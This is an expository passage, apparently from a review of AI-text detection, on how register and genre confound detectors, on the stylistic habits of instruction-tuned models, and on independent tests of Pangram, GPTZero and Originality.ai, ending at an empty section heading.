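To test his classifier, Kirichenko made 18 splits of the corpus, each holding back something different, such as one genre, one model or a set of topics. AUROC was computable in 13 of them, because the test texts in the other five were all human. The baselines gave these median results:

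| Information available | AUROC | False-positive rate at a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.000 | 100% |
| 22 style features | 0.997 | 3.8% |
| Four formatting features | 0.978 | 1.2% |
| Genre | 0.667 | 100% |
| Length | 0.436 | 63% |

A classifier given only the name of each text's source ranked the texts perfectly, which was possible because no source in the corpus supplied both human and machine texts. It also labelled every human text from an unfamiliar platform machine-written. Both results can occur together because such a classifier can give a very high score to the model it trained on but has no information about a new platform, so it gives that platform a middling score. Here the middling score was above 0.5.

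The genre baseline's low score of 0.667 probably shouldn't reassure anyone, because origin and genre still coincide almost everywhere in the corpus. SEO was the only genre with both human and machine texts. Kirichenko always kept academic papers, news and translations out of training, so in most splits the genre-only classifier had no training data on the genres of the human texts it had to rank. If it ranked machine analytical and commercial texts above those human texts and machine SEO texts below them, it would get two comparisons in three right, and the low score would come from how he split the corpus.

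Error rates by genre show what this does to people's writing:

| Human texts | Median false-positive rate | Rate with all SEO texts held back |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| Translations | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| SEO articles | 2.6% | 37.7% |
| News | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The right-hand column is the study's closest match to the worked example. With SEO articles also held back, the only human texts left for training were 180 pieces of free-form prose, while the machine texts were analytical and commercial. The classifier could do well by learning to tell personal writing from business writing. It then flagged more than half of the human-written academic papers, all published before 2022, compared with 4% to 10% in splits where it could train on human SEO articles. Over all the human texts in the test, holding back SEO articles raised the false-positive rate to 31%, against a median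 of 3.8%.

In every split, academic papers had the highest median rate of the three genres Kirichenko tested, 4.3 points above the other human texts. He calls this an asymmetry by register. But all 167 texts he marked as formal are academic papers, so, as he says, his data can't separate the effect of formal register from that of the academic genre.

### Verdicts that changed with the formatting

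Kirichenko also edited 60 documents in ten ways and recorded how often the classifier changed its verdict. The most dramatic case came from removing the marks for bold and other emphasis from a text by Nemotron. The classifier's software received the same 14,485 characters of text before and after the edit, but without the marks it counted bold lines as ordinary prose instead of headings. The estimated probability of machine origin fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that he could apply.

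That example is a single document, and on average the same edit flipped about 2% of verdicts. Replacing long dashes flipped none. Repeating every fourth sentence flipped 109 of 464 verdicts, always from machine to human, while cutting the text by a similar amount flipped four. Kirichenko traces the difference to the software that extracted the human texts from web pages, which sometimes copied passages twice. Repeated sentences occurred only in human documents, so the classifier had learned to associate them with people. He had corrected 103 documents for this fault before the final run, but enough of the pattern remained to affect the verdicts.

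### Which of the Russian results hold up

Kirichenko worked alone, labelled the sources himself and owns the style index that he tested. He discloses all of this and reports results unfavourable to the index. He registered the comparison of briefs in advance, but wrote the detailed specifications for the other three scores after seeing the index's results. The human texts date from before 2022 and the machine texts from 2026, so age also coincides with origin. He planned three statistical models to separate the effects of origin, genre and source, but none gave a usable estimate.

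Most of these problems don't affect the comparison of briefs, because it doesn't use the human texts. The same model doing the same task got a different score when the instructions changed. When the brief told the model to avoid machine features, surprisal and the style index changed too consistently across 45 tasks to be chance. The effects were small, and they don't show how a commercial detector would react.

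The finding about sources also holds as a claim about the corpus. The source's name gives a perfect score, so a high AUROC on these texts can't be credited to origin, whatever language they are in. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's arXiv results show the same for formatting in English, with different data and detectors built by others, so the problem isn't peculiar to one author's pipeline.

The false-positive rates are less certain. The jump to 52% shows that a classifier can mislabel much formal human writing when its human training texts are all informal, but the size of the jump depends on 180 pieces of prose and one way of splitting the corpus. Testing whether formality itself raises the risk of false positives would require formal writing from several genres, with both human and model text from each platform.

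## Whether language models write in a register of their own

A crossed design treats register and origin as separate influences on a detector's score. If the objection is right and language models have a register of their own, these influences overlap, and a detector can measure authorship partly by measuring register.

Registers are defined by situation, so a "machine register" would have to be a set of grammatical features that appear at different rates in model text than in human text written for the same situation. The differences would also have to be similar across many situations. Several teams have used Biber's features to look for such a set.

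### Five hundred more words in the same style

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and TV scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave the first to six models to continue, and compared each continuation with the second passage. Four of the models were instruction-tuned (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Llama 3), and the researchers told them to continue in the same style, tone and diction. The other two were *base models*, versions of Llama 3 without instruction tuning, which continue whatever text they receive.

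The instruction-tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech. The table gives GPT-4o's rates for five features, with invented examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Hoping for a quick repair, she rang the landlord" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clauses as subjects | "That the boiler had failed was obvious" | 2.6 times |
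| Nominalisations | "installation", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "safe and reliable" | 1.9 times |
| Passives with no agent | "The boiler was replaced" | about half |

Vocabulary followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its continuations and "amidst" in 27%. Neither word would stand out in a novel, but GPT-4o used them in every kind of text.

Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the source of a passage from its Biber features alone. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven sources, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. It attributed only 4.2% of model texts to people and 9.8% of human texts to a model.

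The base models used most features at close to human rates. A simple classifier distinguished their text from human text with only about 75% accuracy, compared with a typical 93% to 98% for the instruction-tuned models. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning produces the dense style. The comparison is imperfect because only the tuned models received an instruction along with the text.

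In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), even the base versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo differed from human text on 17 to 20 of 24 features. The average difference was larger after instruction tuning in three of four pairs of models. For OLMo-1B it was about 13 times larger, mostly because the tuned version put headings in nearly every answer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to increase some differences from human style that base models already have.

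### The same shift in English and Czech

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) also had models continue human texts, but they measured whole dimensions of register. They tested 16 models on a British English corpus and a Czech corpus. They used Biber's dimensions for English and, for Czech, the eight dimensions from the experiment in which 200 people each wrote four letters.

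People's style changes over the course of a text. In the English corpus, the second half of a human-written text averaged 1.5 points more informational than the first on Dimension 1. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human halves.

Most models shifted English texts in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational than the originals (Dimension 1), more explicit in what they referred to (Dimension 3), less abstract (Dimension 5) and about as narrative. The drop in abstraction fits Reinhart and colleagues' finding about passives, which load on Dimension 5. The shift therefore isn't simply towards academic prose, which is dense but full of passives. The shared style of chat models combines features that people don't usually use together, which makes it more useful as evidence than density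 alone.

Not every model had this style. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, differed from the originals about as much as the two human halves differed from each other. GPT-3.5, when given the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself under a short prompt. Part of the default model style therefore comes from instructions that the user never sees.

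The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, was nearly 40 standard errors from human text, and even the worst models in English were barely farther away. The comparison between languages is rough because standard errors shrink as a corpus grows, but several models differed from human text on all eight Czech dimensions, while none did on every English dimension. A detector that relies on register may therefore have larger differences to detect in Czech, though it would need Czech human texts for comparison.

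### Essays that resemble encyclopedia entries

A model asked to continue a text has an example of the target register. People more often just ask for an essay, and models may then fail to distinguish between registers that people write differently, an effect known as *register levelling*. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* tested this with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, using 50 student essays, 50 Wikipedia entries, and ChatGPT texts on the same topics.

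The human essays and Wikipedia entries differed clearly on the main dimension of function-word use, but ChatGPT's 1,000-word essays and encyclopedia pages did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). On a register dimension for information density, both kinds of ChatGPT text were close to the human Wikipedia entries, even though the model had been asked to write the essays as a college student.

The differences between the genres shrank less when the prompt simply asked for "a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article". ChatGPT's essays and articles then differed significantly from each other, though less than the human ones did.

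Larger samples also suggest that levelling is partial. In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) calculated Biber features for 467,985 texts from the RAID benchmark, averaged them for each combination of genre and source, and plotted the averages on two principal components. The averages for each genre were close together whether people or models wrote the texts, so a model's recipes resembled human recipes more than they resembled the same model's poems.

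Genre therefore influenced style more than origin did, but origin was still recoverable. A random forest using the same features had an AUROC of 0.98 across all eight genres. Within genres, the chat models usually clustered together, and human text often clustered with the base models. A detector that looks only at how dense a text is will mostly respond to genre, so it has a better chance of responding to origin if it measures how dense the text is for its genre.

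### How far models are from people in five registers

If language models had a single register of their own, their writing would differ from human writing in the same way in every kind of text. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested this on everyday conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories from an online forum and BBC news. Seven instruction-tuned open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families wrote 600 texts in each register. The prompts described the situation and gave details such as a paper's abstract or the speakers' ages, but contained none of the original text.

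The researchers compared whole collections using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(\text{human}, \text{human})} + \overline{k(\text{model}, \text{model})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{human}, \text{model})}$$

Here *k* is the similarity of two texts' 67 Biber features, which is 1 for identical profiles and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The bars denote averages over pairs of texts. If average similarity were 0.50 among human texts, 0.54 among model texts and 0.45 between the two groups, the squared distance would be 0.14. The distance is zero only when the two distributions match, so it would still be large for a model that repeatedly wrote the average human text.

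Two samples of human text from the same register were at most about 0.0025 apart. Every model's text was further than that from human text in every register, and the gap was much larger in conversation than in how-to articles. Model size didn't determine the ranking. The Qwen models were closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B was closest in research papers and how-to articles.

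The gap between human and model texts in conversation probably overstates the effect of authorship, because the human texts were transcripts of people talking, while the models were writing a script. A playwright with the same brief would also miss some features of spontaneous speech, and the experiment did not include human-written scripts for comparison.

Nieth and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to separate human from model text using the same features:

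| Register | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 98.8% | 0.999 |
| BBC news | 95.4% | 0.992 |
| Research introductions | 95.1% | 0.989 |
| Forum stories | 92.3% | 0.970 |
| How-to articles | 92.0% | 0.981 |
| All five together | 88.1% | 0.949 |

Classifiers trained on one register at a time all did better than the one trained on the mixture. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so it works best when models differ from people on that feature in the same direction in every register. In all five registers, all the models used longer words than people, and with few exceptions they used more nominalisations and participial clauses. But they used more ordinary nouns than people in conversation, stories and how-to articles and fewer in research papers, so no single weight for ordinary nouns suits every register.

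These results support a modest version of the objection. Chat models share a core of habits in nearly every register, and a detector that responds to those habits is detecting origin. Much of the remaining difference between model and human writing depends on the register, so a detector can use it only by comparison with human writing of the same kind. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5 without that comparison, accuracy dropped sharply, and the classifiers trained on base models did no better than guessing.

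### A person who writes like a chatbot

Some people write in a style close to the models' default because their work calls for it. Encyclopedia editors are the clearest example, since ChatGPT's essays and human Wikipedia entries were about equally dense. A detector that treats density as a sign of machine authorship would wrongly flag the editors' writing.

The same data suggest a way to reduce the error. A second register dimension separated ChatGPT's texts from both kinds of human text. ChatGPT's texts had more nominalisations and more pairs joined by "and", and fewer adverbs and passives, a pattern that isn't common in earlier research on human registers. Their 50 most frequent words also included 18 content words, such as "ethical" and "challenges", compared with 2 in the human texts. The researchers derived the dimension from the same texts it separates, which makes it look more effective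 than it is, and 50 entries and one model from 2023 aren't enough to estimate an error rate for today's editors.

Some human texts will still look like a model's. In Reinhart and colleagues' test, the classifier attributed nearly one human passage in ten to a model, although its training data included human writing from the same genres. When a person writes this way, a detector that uses only register can identify the style correctly and still be wrong about whether a person or a model wrote the text.

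### A model told to write like a forum post

Language models can sometimes avoid their default style. For the forum stories, Nieth and colleagues told the models that they were participants in an online creative-writing forum. This register had the lowest AUROC, and the Qwen models no longer overused nominalisations and participial clauses, two of the most reliable signs of machine text elsewhere. The classifier was still right 92.3% of the time, but it had been trained on stories written to the same instructions, an advantage that a detector in ordinary use wouldn't have.

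Showing the models up to three human examples usually made little difference, although it brought Llama 8B's stories and news much closer to human text. When six models imitated individual review writers in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), each model's reviews still formed their own cluster, with more variety in some models than in others. This suggests that models differ in style even when they imitate the same writers, so one machine register can't describe them all.

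Users can prompt a model to write in a particular register. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, had small Llama models describe a sample text in Biber's terms and then rewrite another text to match. On tasks that included imitating Reddit users, the rewrites matched the target style as well as or better than rewrites from other prompts, and they preserved much more of the meaning. The study compared prompts, so its results don't show that the rewrites would pass as human, but anyone can disguise a text using the features that a register-based detector relies on.

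The base version of Llama 3.1 is a harder problem for the objection. Given 500 words of a human text, it continued in nearly the same register, with no attempt to disguise its output. That output is as much machine-written as ChatGPT's, so the distinctive register must come from particular models under particular instructions, not from machine origin as such.

### A writer who has picked up model habits

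People's writing may also become more like the models'. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences from before ChatGPT and listed the words the model used far more often than journalists had. In English, "emphasize" occurred in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 continuations and 16 of the human ones. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the use of each language's top 20 such words in real news rose by 15.1% on average, while the use of matched words that the model didn't overuse fell by 4.5%. Journalists may have adopted the words, or chatbots may have written or edited some of the articles, so published writing is poor evidence that people themselves write differently.

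Editing by a model can also add model vocabulary to a text whose writer never adopted that vocabulary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured how much the vocabulary changed between a person's first draft and a revision, on a scale where 0 means no change. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and model revisions averaged 0.476.

Unscripted speech is better evidence because people don't paste chatbot answers into live conversations. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with chatbots, 14 became more common and 6 less common. The overall increase across the 20 words was statistically significant, while a group of synonyms showed no significant change. The declines in "crucial" and "realm" were also significant.

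Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts that they had screened for spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, after the word had become known as a sign of chatbot writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

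Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The experiment shows that a short exchange can change someone's word choice for at least a few minutes, but not that a chatbot has more influence than a human partner would.

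So far, the drift in people's speech is small compared with the difference between people and models. "Intricate" rose 47%, from 2.75 to 4.04 uses per million words, in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, while GPT-4o used it 119 times as often as people did in Reinhart and colleagues' data. The two speech studies counted only words, so they give no evidence that people are adopting participial clauses or noun-heavy sentences.

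Scientific writing has changed more, though unevenly. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that slightly over a thousand words shifted in frequency, most strongly in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics. That is about 7% of the 14,484 common words it tested, a noticeable change for a detector that counts common words, though the paper calls it negligible beside the millions of distinct words in its data. So the human baseline for computer science papers differs between 2020 and 2026.

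The preference for "delve" is much weaker in GPT-5 than in earlier GPT models, so a detector that still relied on the word could flag people who had picked it up and miss the newer model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which analyses 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that a list of marker words validated for one year soon goes out of date.

### When register is evidence of origin

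How much a dense, noun-heavy style reveals about a text's origin depends on how common it is in machine texts and in human texts of the same kind. If 60% of machine-written forum replies have the style and 2% of human ones do, it is 30 times as common in the machine texts. If a fifth of all replies are machine-written, then of 1,000 replies, 120 machine-written and 16 human ones would have the style, so 88% of the replies with the style would be machine-written. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, again with a fifth of the texts machine-written. All the shares are invented.

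| Texts and feature | Machine texts with it | Human texts with it | Chance that a text with it is machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum replies, dense style | 60% | 2% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, dense style | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia entries, dense style with few passives | 70% | 5% | 78% |
| Forum replies, models told to write like the forum's users | 10% | 2% | 56% |
| Forum replies, after people adopt the style | 60% | 10% | 60% |

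Register is good evidence in the first row because the model has written in its default style, which people in that situation seldom use. It is weak evidence in the second row because editors also write densely. The third row shows that a more unusual combination of features can help. When users tell models to imitate the forum, the style is less reliable evidence of machine authorship where it appears, and its absence means little because 90% of the machine-written replies now lack it.

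The shares have to describe the people and models writing in that register, and a detector's developer can estimate them only from recent samples of both. An essay a student submits in 2026 may come from a model released that autumn, under a system prompt that nobody outside the company has seen, or from a student who has spent three years reading chatbot answers. Figures from GPT-3.5 and from student essays collected before ChatGPT are a poor guide to either share for such an essay.

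## What detectors trained on matched human and machine text measure

A classifier trained on recent human and machine samples of every kind of writing can learn how common each style is in each group. Pangram's developers also match the samples so that register doesn't predict the label. For each human text, they have a language model write one on the same topic, in the same genre and of about the same length.

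### How Pangram's developers build the pairs

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they paired human documents with machine-written counterparts. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews, 7 million books, 3 million scientific papers and 23,000 student essays. For a review, they gave a language model the star rating, the name of the business and the word count. For a student essay, they had the model suggest a title and then write an essay of the same length under it. Some prompts also contained the opening sentences of the original, which steers the model towards the original's style. They also removed remarks such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the model's output, because a classifier would otherwise learn to look for them.

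They then trained a neural network on the labelled pairs. Adding randomly chosen pairs soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 40,000 examples per kind of text, and accuracy never rose above 98%, probably because most texts were too easy to teach the network anything new. So they looked for difficult ones:

1. Run the current detector over the pool of human texts.
2. Collect texts that it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 of each kind.
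3. Have a language model write a counterpart to each.
4. Add the texts and their counterparts to the training data and retrain.
5. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

The third step keeps the data matched. If the developers added only the wrongly flagged human texts, the detector could learn to label all similar text as human. Adding the machine-written counterparts forces it to learn a finer distinction.

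Emi and Spero kept about 4 million human texts out of this process and used them to measure false-positive rates:

| Human texts | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Creative writing | 1.51% | 0.02% |
| Books | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |

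Before retraining, the detector made the most mistakes on Wikipedia, even though its training data contained a machine counterpart for each human article. That fits the evidence that chatbots write like encyclopedia editors by default. Retraining almost eliminated the errors, but these figures don't measure whether the detector missed more machine text as a result.

### What matching removes

Suppose leases make up 3% of the human half of the training data. Matching ensures that they also make up 3% of the machine half. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the probability that a text of register *r* is machine-written is

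$$P(\text{machine} \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{machine})}{P(r \mid \text{machine}) + P(r \mid \text{human})} = \frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.03} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Matched data has the same proportion of machine text in every register, so recognising a lease, even perfectly, doesn't by itself help a classifier tell who wrote it. Register can still help in combination with other features, since dense prose is stronger evidence of machine authorship in a forum post than in a contract.

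The paired human and machine texts match in topic, genre and length, but not in grammar. A chatbot's version of a research introduction will probably still have more participial clauses than the original, and the detector can use that difference. It therefore measures how models and people write differently when doing the same task, including any grammatical habits that make up a machine register. Pangram describes the result as a kind of map that places writers with similar styles close together. Human and machine texts form separate clusters on it, and ChatGPT and Claude occupy different regions, which suggests that the detector has learned several model styles rather than one.

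Matching can't remove register as a cue for kinds of text that the developers didn't include. The pool that Emi and Spero list has no contracts or other legal documents, so it wouldn't have taught the 2024 detector how a solicitor's lease differs from a chatbot's. They tested this situation by keeping email out of training. The detector flagged 6.60% of emails from the archive of the energy company Enron before the retraining on other kinds of text, and under 1% afterwards (the report gives both 0.8% and 0.00%). It missed about 2% of machine-written emails. Once they trained it on Enron emails too, it made no errors on 1,000 that they had held back. Training on other registers therefore helped with an unfamiliar one, but training on that register helped more.

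The company's detector also flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays that had caused many false positives in 2023. Emi and Spero kept those essays out of training, but their pool included 165,000 other texts by learners of English.

### Independent tests in six genres

These are the company's own figures. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) independently tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2's output. The human texts, all from before 2020, were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 passages from résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, following its content and structure without copying its wording. The lengths matched closely; human news articles,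 for example, averaged 460 words and the machine versions 458.

The table gives each detector's lowest AUROC against any of the four models.

| Genre | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.397 |
| Novels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.611 |
| News | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.396 |
| Blogs | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.567 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.627 |
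| Restaurant reviews | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

All three commercial detectors separated human from machine résumés almost perfectly. Résumés are among the most formulaic documents people write, so this suggests that predictable human writing did not confuse the detectors. Reviews were the hardest, probably because they are short. The Amazon reviews averaged 80 words, while the résumé passages averaged 790.

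Training on labelled examples doesn't guarantee an accurate detector, as RoBERTa's scores show. Its AUROC on news was below 0.5 for all four models, so it tended to rate journalists' articles as more machine-like than the machine versions. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago summary of the study, reports false-positive rates of about 30% to 78% for RoBERTa. Only Pangram kept false positives at or below 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect machine text.

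The test may slightly overstate Pangram's performance, because Pangram's training data may include some of the test passages. Jabarian and Imas took their reviews from public collections of Amazon and Yelp reviews and their novels from Project Gutenberg. Emi and Spero used the same three sources for their own benchmark and trained Pangram on millions of reviews and books.

### Larger collections, and the source of the ideas

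Random web pages are a harder test of false positives because nobody has sorted them into familiar genres. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period when there should have been almost no machine text.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested Pangram 4.1 on 24 public benchmarks of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. It flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people and caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. One member of the team works at Pangram. The 3% miss rate is several times higher than the 0.34% the company reports from its own evaluation of Pangram 4 in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

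Desai and colleagues also separated a text's prose from its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. In one of their collections, people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. In the sample the team examined most closely, Pangram labelled 96% of such texts human, and it labelled 96.5% of texts whose ideas and prose both came from a model as machine-written. The detector evidently responds to the origin of the prose, so a student who takes an entire argument from a chatbot but writes it up personally will usually pass the detector.

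The team did not score Pangram on human drafts that a model had edited. The benchmarks count a text as machine prose after any editing by a model, even where the median edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing, so the correct label for these drafts depends on the definition.

### Missed imitations in scientific writing

Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on writing by 99 authors, divided equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Each author contributed five passages of about 500 words from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author, one imitating the author's style from samples and the other responding only to a short request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors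 couldn't rely on format.

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blogs flagged, of 165 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Human fiction flagged, of 165 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Human science flagged, of 165 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain machine text missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitated blogs missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitated fiction missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitated science missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

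Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written scientific passages as machine-written. Each detector's actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or a little higher because passages by one author resemble each other. This result does not support the concern that formal writing attracts false accusations.

All three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific imitations but only 1% to 5% of the fiction. Scientific writing alone can't explain the higher miss rate, because the detectors caught nearly every scientific passage that a model wrote from a plain request. The higher rate requires both a conventional register and a model imitating it. One reason, suggested by the Czech letters, may be that conventional kinds of text leave less room for individual variation. A few samples may therefore give a model most of what it needs to write like a particular scientist,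 but much less of what it needs to write like a particular novelist.

The number of misses also depended on which model wrote the text. Pangram missed 4 of Claude's 33 scientific imitations, 5 of GPT-5.5's 33 and 16 of Gemini's 33, though these samples are small. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

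Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 passages of human fiction and one of human science, and it missed 5 imitations of fiction and 29 of science. Its scores apparently run higher for fiction, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so a single cut-off works poorly across genres, as it does with raw perplexity.

### The lowest error any detector can reach

When human and machine writing in a register overlap, some errors are unavoidable. Schnell derives the limit by imagining an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely a person and a model are to produce each possible text. It always chooses the likelier source. If human and machine texts are equally common, it is wrong about a text *x* with a probability of half the smaller of the two likelihoods. Adding these up over all texts gives its error rate:

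$$\text{lowest error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\} = \frac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV})$$

P_H is the probability that a person writes a given text, and P_A is the probability that a model does. TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities over all possible texts. It is 0 when people and models are equally likely to write each text, and 1 when no text could come from both.

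The limit applies separately within each register. In the table, invented shares stand in for the probabilities of individual texts.

| Phrasing | Human science | Machine science | Human fiction | Machine fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 30% | 5% | 88% | 2% |
| Conventional | 68% | 35% | 10% | 8% |
| Typical of chatbots | 2% | 60% | 2% | 90% |

For science, the smaller shares are 5%, 35% and 2%, which add up to 42%, so the total variation distance is 0.58 and the lowest possible error is 21%. For fiction, they add up to 12%, and the lowest possible error is 6%. The ideal detector classifies conventional scientific prose as human because people write more of it, so it wrongly flags only 2% of human science but misses 40% of machine science. Overlap in a conventional register can therefore appear almost entirely as misses, as in Epoch AI's results.

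Averaging over registers hides the difference between them. If a test is half science and half fiction, and the register of each text is obvious, the total variation distance between human and machine text is the average of 0.58 for science and 0.88 for fiction, or 0.73, and the lowest possible error is 13.5%. If all the human texts are fiction and all the machine texts are science, as in a badly confounded benchmark, the distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero.

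A detector's results can also be used to estimate how much human and machine text overlap. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) states that accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The share of machine texts a detector catches, minus the share of human texts it flags, is therefore at most TV. Pangram caught 74 of the 99 imitated scientific passages and flagged no human ones, so TV in that sample is at least about 0.75, and the lowest possible error is at most about 13%. For imitated fiction, the same calculation gives a TV of at least 0.99 and an error of at most 0.5%.

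These figures are upper bounds on the unavoidable error, so they don't establish that any of Pangram's misses were unavoidable. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that scientific prose contains more signal a detector can use. They trained small classifiers on single sentences from scientific abstracts and machine rewrites of them. When the machine sentences in training and testing came from the same model, accuracy was almost always above 89%. The models were rewriting abstracts, not imitating particular scientists, and such imitations may be harder to detect. Still, Pangram's unfamiliarity with them probably explains some of its misses.

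The distance also changes with the length of the text and the instructions given to the model. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but may not make it better. Epoch AI's comparisons illustrate the effect of instructions because they used two kinds of prompt but the same human scientists.

### Transfer to other kinds of text

Even when human and machine texts are matched, the difference a detector learns in one register may not hold in another. To study this, Xia and colleagues took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven models write a counterpart to each text. They asked for similar lengths and removed titles, lists and other formatting from the machine texts. They trained a separate detector for each combination of domain, model and prompting method.

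The detectors were nearly perfect on new texts from the domain they were trained on. Those trained on abstracts did worst on other domains, with accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on reviews or answers to questions were more accurate on news. Each training set covered only one domain and matched its human and machine texts by topic, so the detectors can't have learned to separate domains. The ones trained on abstracts must have learned how machine abstracts differ from human ones, and machine-written news differs from human-written news in other ways.

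Xia and colleagues tried to explain such failures with 80 linguistic features. For each, they measured the gap between human and machine text in the training data and in the test data, and checked whether accuracy varied with the change. Several of the features that mattered most also appear in Biber's dimensions:

- The passive voice had a correlation of about 0.29 with accuracy on unfamiliar domains. Abstracts contain many passives.
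- The past tense had a correlation of 0.42 with accuracy on unfamiliar models for one type of detector.
- The pronoun "it" had a correlation of 0.39 for the other type.

A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy. After Xia and colleagues corrected for testing many features, none remained significant for transfer between domains, although at least 15 did for transfer between models. They suspect that broader shifts in the text cause the failures between domains. This is consistent with an explanation based on register, because registers differ in many features that change together, and testing one feature at a time is a weak way to detect that. Scoring the texts on whole dimensions would be a better test, though a correlation still couldn't establish the cause.

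### Transfer to another language

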